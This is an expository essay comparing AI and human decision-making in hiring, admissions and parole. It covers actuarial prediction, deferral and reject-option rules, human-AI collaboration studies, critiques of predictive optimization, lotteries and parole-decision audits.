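Software can score 10,000 applications in a day, and a second round costs little more. If it is as accurate as human readers, this speed and low cost may be reason enough to use it.

An organization can also rerun a formula after changing only an applicant's name, or apply a proposed cut-off to last year's applicants. A recruiter can't reread a file as if for the first time. Schuessler describes an early audit of this kind, in which a researcher compared the forecasts of Illinois's new 1938 parole table with what 1,108 men did after their release in 1939 and 1940. Their violation rates were about 13% lower than forecast on average. Another researcher, Lloyd Ohlin, then worked out how to update the table every year, which he could do because it gave a number for each group. But a board that had followed the old table automatically might have kept men in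 prison on an inflated estimate of their risk. The audit could also check the forecasts only for people the board released.

Supporters of AI-only decisions also argue that a human veto brings back the errors that the software removed. Suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who reversed 20 decisions at random would overturn about 16 correct ones and fix 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 correct. Real reviewers don't choose at random, but they improve the results only if more than half of their reversals are of decisions the software got wrong. The managers who made the most exceptions seem to have been poor at picking out those decisions. Hoffman and colleagues also cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm did better than judges at choosing whom to detain before trial.

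Dawes thought that vetoes could be unfair as well as inaccurate. If a university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. He once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview, and ask how it could tell what she was like. Dawes thought that it couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped, but that her grades at least recorded three and a half years of her work. He considered it conceited to trust a half-hour conversation over that record, and thought applicants suffered for it.

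### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to following a formula. In his example, an equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the movies tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Similar cases include a prisoner whose illness has left him unable to walk since his last review and an applicant whose file contains another person's test score.

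Meehl accepted such exceptions but thought people saw far too many of them. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it almost certainly rules out the trip. Most overrides rest on impressions that are harder to check and much less closely tied to later behavior, such as a recruiter's sense that an applicant lacks drive or a board member's feeling that an apology is unconvincing. If decisive facts came up often and experts recognized them, experts with extra information should have won more than 8 of the 136 comparisons.

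Experience doesn't necessarily correct the habit of making exceptions. Dawes points out that people remember the exceptions that worked. Some exceptions also work partly because they were made, as when an admissions officer takes a chance on a student and the program's teaching then helps the student succeed.

An organization that accepts Meehl's argument could let people override the formula only when a verified fact clearly changes the forecast. If the same fact kept turning up, the organization could add it to the formula. But if AI decides alone, nobody reads the file, so such a fact comes to light only if the applicant or prisoner knows it matters and can report it.

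## The case for dividing cases between AI and people

An organization could let AI decide the cases where the answer looks clear and have people read the rest. Supporters accept that software may predict better than people on average. But that average includes both files where the software's predictions are almost certain and files where they are close to guesses, and supporters would use limited staff time on the second group.

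### When to refer a case

C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, published the basic rule for when a machine should decline to classify something in 1970. Engineers call this the "reject option", a confusing name here because the machine is declining to make a decision, not rejecting the applicant. In the standard version, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every declined case carries a fixed penalty of less than 1.

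Selection decisions need a separate loss for each kind of error. Let p be the estimated probability that a candidate is suitable, a the loss from accepting an unsuitable candidate, and b the loss from rejecting a suitable one. Let K be the total expected loss from having a person review the case, including losses from that person's mistakes.

- Accepting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)a on average.
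- Rejecting is wrong with probability p, so it costs pb.
- Referring the case costs K.

The AI should accept if (1 − p)a ≤ K, reject if pb ≤ K, and otherwise refer the case. If a wrong rejection is four times as bad as a wrong acceptance (a = 1 and b = 4) and K is 0.15, the AI accepts anyone with p of at least 0.85 (1 − 0.15) and rejects only those with p of 0.0375 or less (0.15 ÷ 4).

| Chance of being suitable | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
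|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.80 | 0.15 | Accept |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.15 | Refer |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Refer |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.15 | Reject |

Nine in ten of the people in the third row are unsuitable, and they still get a human reader.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that review is worthwhile only if the loss from reviewing a case is low enough. With these losses for errors, the hardest case is a candidate with p = 0.2, for whom accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss of 0.8. If K were above 0.8, the AI should decide every case.

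The rule requires an organization to state how bad each error is, which many would rather leave vague. A parole board that fears headlines about released prisoners will choose a high value for a, and a prisoner's lawyer would argue for a higher b. The rule also treats each case separately. That suits parole, but an employer with ten places can't accept all 40 people who meet the 0.85 threshold. It would have to raise the threshold, and the harm from a wrong acceptance would then include denying the place to a better applicant.

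### AI that may accept but never reject

The cut-off for automatic rejection is K/b, so it falls as b rises. If the software never estimates anyone's chance at below 2% and K is 0.15, it rejects nobody when b is above 7.5. Under this protocol, AI may accept people but only a person can reject them.

K rises with b rather than staying at 0.15, because reviewers also reject suitable people and a higher b makes those mistakes count for more. But if a reviewer wrongly rejects one suitable candidate in five, sending her the case still avoids four-fifths of the expected loss from automatic rejection. If b is high enough, that saving outweighs her time and her other mistakes. The argument fails only if she rejects everybody the AI would have rejected, in which case no value of b justifies paying her.

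An accept-only protocol gives people who want human decisions much of what they ask for. Direct admission, in which a college offers places to students who meet a set standard, works this way. But the protocol saves little time when most applicants fail, as at the company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles. And when places are limited, each automatic acceptance leaves one fewer for applicants whose files a person hasn't read yet.

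### Learning when the reviewer is right

The standard rule assigns the same penalty to every case sent for review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty vary, which is more realistic, since a recruiter may judge engineers well and salespeople badly. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) developed a method they call learning to defer, which estimates this variation from data.

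They train the software on past cases with known outcomes, together with the decisions that a human made in those cases. When the software decides a case, the training procedure charges it for its own error. When it passes the case on, the procedure charges it for the human's error:

total cost = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × AI's error + s × human's error]

Here s is 1 if the software passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. Over many cases, the software learns to pass on those that the human is more likely to get right. If the human's errors are equally serious in every case, the method reduces to the standard rule, but otherwise the two can give different results. For example, software with only 60% confidence in its decisions about career changers should still decide their cases if recruiters get them right half the time.

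Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. A second computer model simulated the judge. It had one extra piece of information, whether the defendant had later reoffended violently, and made errors in 24% of cases, compared with 29% for the software. In one version, they made the simulated judge unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions about younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the software. The combination still did better than either alone, because the software passed more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to the simulated judge.

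No real judge knows who will commit a violent crime later, so the size of the gain means little. The test shows that even a judge who is worse on average can improve the result, if the software can identify where the judge is reliable. But younger defendants would have been less likely to get a human decision because the judge was bad at judging people their age. This makes sense for accuracy but is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person deserves individual consideration. The method also needs data on what happened to people the organization turned down, which the organization rarely has.

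Software can also work better when its instructions cover what happens after it has finished. The University of Florida's *To hire the right job candidate* describes work by two of its management professors, Heng Xu and Nan Zhang, on tools that screen résumés. A tool set up to choose ten people to hire picks safe candidates. If its instructions specify that interviews will follow, it can include riskier candidates who might be outstanding, because the interviewers can reject the others. In a test on data from almost 8,000 employees of one large company, this change cut interviewing costs by 11%.

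### Asking people about part of a case

An organization can also divide a single file between AI and people. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which AI rates every factor in a file and a person judges only a few of them. A factor is worth a person's time if human judgments of it vary in ways that the AI's rating doesn't predict, and if that variation matters to the outcome. For example, a person may have a lot to add if the AI gives nearly everyone the same mark for originality, but nothing to add if it rates everyone's writing a point too high and still ranks them correctly.

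They tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, predicting the average reviewer score each paper received on a ten-point scale. Predictions from a small language model's ratings of ten aspects of each paper were off by about 0.70 points on average. With human judgments of all ten aspects, the error fell to 0.481. Combining the AI ratings with human judgments of just three aspects did as well, with an error of 0.475. The three aspects were always originality, significance, and whether the evidence supports the claims, so a fixed list worked as well as choosing aspects separately for each paper.

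A language model extracted the human judgments from old reviews, so no reviewer answered any questions. The method had to predict the scores in those same reviews. In a stricter test, the judgments came from one reviewer and the scores from the others. Three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement from all ten.

A parole board could use the same idea by having software summarize the prisoner's record while a member concentrates on the release plan. Tan and colleagues don't claim that this would save hours, because the reader still has to understand the file. The method also misses factors that seldom come up. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the method never selected it, and it would likewise miss the broken leg in Meehl's example. Tan and colleagues propose a list of factors that people always judge, and they would also leave the final decision to a person.

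### A test with job interviews

All these rules depend on estimates of how people or software will perform. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) looked instead at whether an interview answer contains enough evidence for any decision. An applicant who doesn't mention testing her code has not shown that she tests it badly, but a scoring system can easily treat her as if she had.

In the study, a language model classified the evidence in each answer as positive, negative or insufficient on three criteria, with quotations. Software then confirmed that the quotations appeared in the answer. The full rule turned a candidate down if any criterion had confirmed negative evidence, advanced one only if all three had confirmed positive evidence, and deferred all other cases. It also compared three wordings of the same answer and deferred all three unless they led to the same decision.

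The final test used 216 synthetic answers to questions about software engineering, customer support and operations. They covered 24 scenarios, with three levels of evidence for each scenario and three wordings for each level. The table compares the decisions with reference answers prepared largely by AI.

| Rule | Share decided | Disagreement among decided cases | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring alone | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 62 |
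| Evidence categories | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) | 16 |
| Evidence and quotation check | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) | 21 |
| Full rule | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) | 32 |

Chow's approach can compare these results by giving each disagreement a penalty of 1 and each deferral a penalty of K. The lowest total penalty comes from scoring alone when K is below about 0.12, from the evidence rule with the quotation check when K is between that and 0.20, and from the evidence rule without the check when K is higher. The full rule never has the lowest total, because comparing the wordings added too many deferrals for the disagreements it removed. The comparison deferred 11 more answers, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Those ten came from five sets of three wordings in which the rule had advanced two answers and deferred the third, so it then deferred all three. The comparison did better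 in an earlier round, where 11 of its 26 extra deferrals were answers that had disagreed with the reference.

These figures measure agreement with AI rather than the quality of hiring, because the same family of models wrote the answers and most of the references. Alsayed also wrote the test scenarios after seeing the earlier round's results. The study didn't follow cases after the system deferred them, so nobody knows whether a human reviewer would have done better.

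### When a combination beats both parts

A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if each has information the other lacks and there is a way to tell which of them to trust in a particular case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further knowledge of how their predictions are related, the only reliable way to combine them is in effect to follow the same party every time. It suggests that a combination might work if one party handles only the obvious cases, but high confidence isn't enough to make a case obvious.

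An AI's advice can make a person's decision worse when both rely on some of the same information. A recruiter who is impressed by a candidate's degree may become too sure of her opinion when she sees a high score that partly reflects the same degree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this double-counting. In the model, the AI's advice always helps when the overlap is small, but the recruiter would do better without the score when the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak.

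*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people alone did better than AI alone, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When AI alone did better, the combination did worse than AI alone by 0.54.

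One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and people advised by AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. Such judgment may come partly from practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the same studies and found tentative signs that people and AI did better together when participants learned how their decisions turned out. Recruiters seldom learn whether they were right to reject someone.

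In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis is mostly about AI advice. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. The meta-analysis therefore gives a good reason to try something other than advice, but it provides very little evidence that dividing the work is better.

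Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested dividing cases between people and AI. They paid people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and, in some conditions, saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw these estimates, and the economists measured how often people were right at each level of the estimate. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. In between, they did better than the AI. The economists used these cut-offs to design arrangements that they tested on new participants.

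| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases beat AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, and showing people the AI's estimate for their share of the cases added almost nothing. If people had reasoned ideally, automation would have been pointless, because they would have followed the AI's estimate whenever it was more informative than what they knew themselves. But the participants trusted their own information too much. An earlier study of radiologists, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), also favored giving most cases to either a person or AI alone, rather than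 to a person with AI assistance.

The benefit shrinks as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and was right 86.4% of the time. The share of statements worth referring to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over AI alone fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. These projections assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's, but they suggest that a division designed around a 2024 model could now be sending people many cases that AI would handle better. The accuracy argument for human review would then depend on people having information that the AI can't get. A parole hearing might provide some, though the 1943 counselors had interviews and still didn't predict more accurately than a two-item equation.

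### If the estimates are wrong

Chow's rule works only if p is accurate. With the costs used earlier, if the software puts an applicant's chance at 3% when it is really 10%, it rejects her at an expected cost of 0.40, when referring her would have cost 0.15. If it makes the same seven-point error with a stronger applicant, estimating 88% instead of 81%, it accepts him at an expected cost of 0.19 instead of 0.15. So the rule is most sensitive to errors among the people it rejects. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown, and cites research showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

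Agarwal and colleagues could correct GPT-4o's estimates because they knew which statements were true. They sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. An employer can't do that for low-scoring applicants because it only sees how the people it hires perform, a problem known as selective labels. To get the missing data, it would have to hire some low-scoring applicants, ideally at random, and few employers would want to.

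### Who gets referred

Software tends to be less certain about groups that are rare in its training data, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), so a deferral rule can treat groups differently without using group membership. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are suitable. The software sorts the first group well, giving half of them a 90% chance of being suitable and the other half a 10% chance. It has little data on the second group and gives everyone in it a 50% chance. Under the cut-offs above, half of the first group get in immediately, while everyone in the second group waits for a person to decide.

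Whether that harms the second group depends on the reviewer. A careful reviewer may help them, but a biased or overloaded one won't, and prisoners seeking parole have to stay in prison while they wait for review. Errors can also become more unequal between groups in the cases that the software decides. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain usually raised its average accuracy, which can hide a widening gap between groups. Abstention worked better for models that were already equally accurate across groups. An organization therefore has to check referrals and errors for each group separately.

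### Reviewers who see only hard cases

If AI settles the clear cases, reviewers get only difficult ones, and an estimate of K based on their old caseload will be too low. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, people judged 73.5% of all statements correctly but only 62% of those on which the AI was evenly split, which was still better than guessing. They also took more care over the evenly split statements, spending about 40% less time on those the AI was sure were true.

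Reviewers can also infer something about a case from the fact that it was sent to them. Agarwal and colleagues account for this, and criticize earlier methods for assuming that people's accuracy stays the same regardless of which cases the AI decides. The problem could be serious under an accept-only protocol, where a recruiter sees only the files that the AI did not accept and may start to assume that they are all weak. Mixing in some unmarked clear cases would make that assumption less reliable, and the organization could also use them as an audit sample, but reading them would take up some of the time saved by dividing the work.

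## The case against deciding by individual prediction

Even when an organization divides its cases carefully between AI and people, its decisions about applicants or prisoners still depend on forecasts of what each person will do. Some critics think this is a mistake and want employers, universities and parole boards to rely less on forecasts about individuals, whether AI or people make them. These critics have proposed other ways to decide.

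### Predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes systems in which an organization uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. For example, a college might use a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. The definition excludes a college that admits everyone above a minimum test score, because a fixed rule involves no machine learning. It also excludes a college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because the model copies past judgments and forecasts nothing. A language model that checks CVs against written criteria would also fall outside the definition, though some of the objections still apply to it.

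Their main example is an imaginary state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. A model predicts each applicant's chance of an accident in the next year, and the state expects to cut teenage accidents by 15% while licensing 10% more teenagers. But the model gives better scores to applicants from wealthy neighborhoods, so some families move there. The predictions are also worse than expected, because the training data included nobody under 16 and the developers used speeding violations in place of accidents, which are rare. Teenagers who fail can't find out why, or plan for when they will pass. An age limit predicts accidents more crudely but avoids most of these problems.

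Wang and colleagues make seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Tutoring can help a student who is about to drop out because of bad grades, but not one who is moving to another city |
| The data measure a substitute for the real goal | A salesperson can close many deals and still be rude to customers |
| New cases differ from the training data | In some places that use one pretrial risk score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so courts detain too many people |
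| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, a risk score with access to 137 facts about a defendant, does about as well as a formula with two |
| Errors affect groups unequally | A score can be equally well calibrated for two groups and still wrongly flag more people in one of them |
| Proper appeals are expensive | Explaining a complex model and reviewing its mistakes takes up staff time that the software was supposed to save |
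| People adapt to the score | Defendants can guess the best answer to a COMPAS question about whether a hungry person has a right to steal |

The most basic of these problems is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella won't affect the rain. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that many policy decisions are like this, but Wang and colleagues say they have not found any. Decisions about prisoners and defendants can change the outcome that the score predicts. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail made reoffending more likely, and other research in which reminders got more defendants to come to court. A judge who sees only a high risk of a missed court date may detain someone who just needed a reminder.

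### Why the critics call these systems illegitimate

Wang and colleagues looked for the seven problems in eight deployed systems, including COMPAS and the hiring platform HireVue, and found at least partial evidence of every problem in every system. They argue, without adopting a particular theory of legitimacy, that the public has accepted such systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. An organization that uses one without delivering those benefits therefore exceeds the power that people have entrusted to it.

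Fixing one problem can also undermine the reasons for using the system. A serious appeals process reduces the savings, and experiments on how decisions affect people can take years. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it. The justification has to be stronger when a government makes the decision, the consequences are severe and the person has no alternative, so parole requires a stronger justification than hiring. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) replaced "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of the journal version with the claim that the approach fails "on its own terms".

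The evidence is uneven, and for Velogica, a life insurance system, it was only partial on all seven points. A system can also fall short of its developer's promises and still predict better than the staff it replaces. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm. Their case therefore depends on whether there are better ways to decide.

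### From fair algorithms to better institutions

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the debate over fair algorithms has focused on too narrow a question. COMPAS, a score courts use when deciding whom to detain, became notorious when the news organization ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no such gap. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they might commit, based on a score that is hard to challenge. Equal error rates wouldn't settle whether that can be justified, and Narayanan doesn't say whether it can.

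He sees a similar problem in hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women equally and still make applicants perform for a machine that measures nothing relevant about them. He suspects employers use these tools partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to identify good workers.

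Narayanan would treat the algorithm as one part of an institution and ask how the whole institution should set its goals, make decisions and handle appeals. One such question is how much risk justifies locking someone up. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to detain before trial.

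He would keep prediction but, for now, limit predictive tools to supporting human decisions. He favors models that estimate how much a person would benefit from help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses this approach, and its coauthors include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. These models still make forecasts about individuals, but a parole board could use one to decide which prisoners to put in a drug program. A risk score alone can't show who would benefit from the program.

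### When targeting high-risk people increases crime

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt had raised a different objection in his 2007 book *Against Prediction*, which traces modern risk scores back to parole tables like Burgess's. Harcourt pointed out that whether concentrating on high-risk people reduces crime depends on how people respond. When the authorities concentrate on one group, everyone else has less to fear and may offend more. Total crime rises if these extra crimes outnumber those prevented in the targeted group.

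Suppose a high-risk group commits 200 crimes a year and a low-risk group commits 100 when police watch both equally. The police then shift their attention to the high-risk group. If many of its members offend because of addiction, its crime may fall by only 5%, or 10 crimes. If crime in the low-risk group rises by 15%, or 15 crimes, the total rises from 300 to 305, even though the forecast was correct about which group commits more crime. This can happen because a risk score estimates how likely people are to offend, not how much enforcement would change their behavior.

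The same thing could happen with parole if longer imprisonment deterred few people in the high-risk group and the prospect of early release made others less afraid of prison. But keeping someone in prison prevents crimes outside it even if the threat of prison never deterred him, so the argument is weaker for parole than for policing. The argument also shows only that targeting can backfire, not how often it does.

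Harcourt also worried that prediction distorts ideas about what punishment is for. Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) draw on his book in *The Recon Approach* to argue that relying only on risk scores puts crime prevention above aims such as proportionate punishment, just because prevention is the easiest to measure. Harcourt concluded that the presumption should be against prediction, and recommended more use of random selection in policing and punishment.

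### Rules, release dates and lotteries

One alternative is a published rule that sorts people into broad categories. Wang and colleagues give the example of the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Older people had priority because age strongly predicted the risk of death, and health workers had priority partly because they deserved it for putting themselves in danger. The public could understand these categories and argue about them. A university could promise a place to anyone with certain grades. But such rules are crude, officials seldom test whether they work, and organized groups can lobby for a category of their own. A rule can also rest on a risk score. Louisiana, for example, bars parole for prisoners unless their computerized score is in the low-risk category.

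For parole, the closest equivalent is presumptive release, in which a prisoner leaves on a fixed date unless the board has a specific reason to refuse, such as recent violence in prison. Prisoners can plan for their release, and the board may need fewer hearings. But some people will commit crimes after release that a board might have foreseen, and legislators may respond by lengthening sentences.

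A presumption in favor of parole may make little difference if it has an exception for risk, because the board still has to predict how risky each prisoner is. Under California law, the board should "normally" grant parole to eligible prisoners, and it may refuse only if a prisoner poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. But Bell and colleagues report that the 6,061 hearings scheduled for 2019 led to only 1,184 grants, about one in five. These hearings mostly concern people serving life sentences, so other prisoners might fare better.

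When places are limited, an organization can choose by lottery among qualified people, as some public schools and medical schools have done. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their argument for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something if something about her, such as need or merit, is a reason in fairness to give it to her. If two people have equally strong claims to one place, a coin toss respects both claims. Broome thought it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he proposed a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

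Suppose three people apply for one job, their chances of doing it well are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and each person's claim to the job equals that chance. In a weighted lottery, each person's chance of selection is her claim divided by 2.0, the sum of the three claims.

| Method | Applicant at 0.9 | Applicant at 0.8 | Applicant at 0.3 | Chance that the new hire does well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
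| Weighted lottery | 45% | 40% | 15% | 77% |
| Equal lottery among those above 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery that gives everyone who meets a minimum standard an equal chance. The employer loses less this way in this example, but the lottery fails Jain and colleagues' test of fairness because the weakest applicant has no chance and the strongest has no better chance than the runner-up.

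The table assumes that the scores are accurate. Jain and colleagues point out that two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant. If the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 is just noise, the employer loses nothing by choosing between those two applicants by lottery. Lotteries also make it less likely that the same people are rejected everywhere when many employers use one model. But a weighted lottery still requires a score for every applicant, so it reduces the influence of the forecast without removing it. Lotteries make little sense for parole, which has no quota.

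### Using AI to check parole decisions

People can also use machine learning to look for inconsistencies in past decisions. Bell and colleagues first applied their version, the Recon Approach, to parole hearings in California. Commissioners decide each case without the software, which later extracts facts from the hearing transcripts, such as the crime, the years served and the date of the last disciplinary write-up. In the first part, reconnaissance, researchers use these facts to study what influences the board's decisions. In the second, reconsideration, software identifies decisions that differ from those in similar cases, so that someone can review them.

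Bell and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the board releases 90% of prisoners who have served over 25 years, completed over 15 rehabilitation programs and had no write-ups in the last five years. The software would flag the 10% whom the board refused. At present, prisoners who are refused parole have little chance of a second look. The governor's office reviews every grant of parole but only a small fraction of refusals, and a prisoner may have to wait up to 15 years for the next hearing.

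Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, studied 35,105 parole hearing transcripts from 2007 to 2019, averaging about 20,000 words each. A commissioner at the 10th percentile of grant rates had granted parole in 4.8% of past cases, compared with 34.4% at the 90th. After Hong controlled for the crime, the disciplinary record, the risk rating and other facts, a prisoner's odds of release were still 2.8 times as high with the more generous commissioner. They were also about twice as high for prisoners who had hired their own lawyer. These are correlations, and private lawyers, for example, may take more promising cases. But differences this large between commissioners are a good reason to check their decisions.

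Reconsideration is less advanced. Bell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the technology for it was not yet fully developed, and Hong's dissertation leaves it for later work. One obstacle was that most language software could then process only about 500 to 1,000 words at once, but today's language models can read a whole transcript.

Decisions can also be consistently unfair, which is a harder problem. If a board often refused parole to Black prisoners, another such refusal would look normal, and the software would be less likely to flag it. Bell and colleagues therefore insist on studying the board's overall patterns as well as individual cases. They would also have reviewers check some randomly chosen cases. If reviewers reversed more of those than of the flagged cases, the software would need adjusting.

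### Rules and people also predict

Supporters of prediction reply that the alternatives involve forecasts too. A minimum driving age reflects the accident risk of young drivers, and a grade requirement reflects a belief about who will pass. Parole boards also make predictions. In Hong's analysis, a psychologist's risk rating predicted the outcome better than any other fact of the case. Prisoners rated "high" had about one-nineteenth the odds of release of those rated "low". If forecasts are unavoidable, it seems better to make them openly, with a method that other people can test.

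Rejecting accurate forecasts can also keep people in prison. Laqueur and Copus used a predictive model to evaluate a parole board's decisions. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the arrest rate, while eliminating racial disparities in release.

Wang and colleagues accept that forecasts helped shape the vaccine categories, but they object to making predictive accuracy the only goal. People who write a rule can also consider what applicants deserve and whether the public will understand the rule, while developers of a predictive system express their values mainly by choosing which outcome to predict. Wang and colleagues add that simple formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning. But such formulas can still score individuals, as Dawes's did.

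Bell and colleagues defend human judgment on other grounds. They argue that parole commissioners can weigh public safety against proportionate punishment and a prisoner's capacity to change. They also think a prisoner benefits from being heard by another person, even if a model would have reached the same decision.

These answers work better for rules than for human discretion. A commissioner who refuses parole because she expects a new crime is also making an individual prediction, probably less consistently than a formula would. Critics of individual prediction should object to hers as well, and of the parole alternatives described here, only a release date with no exception for risk would prevent it. Laqueur and Copus's estimate gives some support to earlier release dates because it suggests that the board was keeping many low-risk people in prison, but they needed a predictive model to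 produce it.

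## Whether AI selects better than people do

Laqueur and Copus estimated that one parole board could have released more than twice as many prisoners without raising the arrest rate. Nobody can check this directly, because those prisoners stayed in prison. In most comparisons between AI and human selection, the records likewise don't show how rejected people would have done, so researchers have had to find ways to work around the missing data.

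### What the records leave out

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and its recruiters hire 40, of whom 28 do well. A vendor then uses its software to pick 40 people from the same applications. The recruiters had hired 25 of those 40 and turned down the other 15.

| Who picked them | Applicants | Did well |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters and AI | 25 | 20 |
| Recruiters only | 15 | 8 |
| AI only | 15 | Unknown |
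| Neither | 45 | Unknown |

The recruiters' success rate is 70% (28 of 40). The AI's would be 50% (20 of 40) if all 15 people whom only the AI picked had failed, and 87.5% (35 of 40) if they had all succeeded. The recruiters' rate falls within that range, so the records aren't enough to tell who selects better, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

Of the AI's picks with known results, 80% did well, a figure the vendor might cite. It partly reflects the recruiters' judgment, because they picked those 25 people too. The comparison depends on the 15 people whom only the recruiters picked and the 15 whom only the AI picked. Eight of the recruiters' 15 did well, so the AI selected better if nine or more of its 15 would have. Estimating that number from hired people with similar CVs could mislead, because the recruiters may have turned the AI's 15 down for something that isn't on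 a CV, such as a bad interview.

Even with complete records, the measured outcome may omit something the decision-makers wanted. Recruiters who passed over a strong programmer may have needed somebody who could talk to customers. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, points out that judges may care about deterrence or retribution as well as risk. If a judge sometimes releases risky defendants because they have small children at home, and researchers count only missed court dates, an algorithm that predicts only those has an unfair advantage.

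### Judges who differ in leniency

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others do. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm on past cases to predict which defendants would get into trouble if released. They then had it choose whom to jail among the defendants that lenient judges had released.

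Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80 of every 100 from a similar group, and 15 of the 80 miss court. The algorithm selects the ten people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judges' 90 to be jailed instead. If six of those ten had missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 missed it, three fewer than among the strict judges' 80. These outcomes are all known because the lenient judges had released all 90.

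This method can test jailing more people than the lenient judges did, but not releasing anyone they jailed, because nobody knows what those people would have done if released. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing risks that aren't in the file. If they were better, the algorithm would get credit for dangerous people the lenient judges had already jailed.

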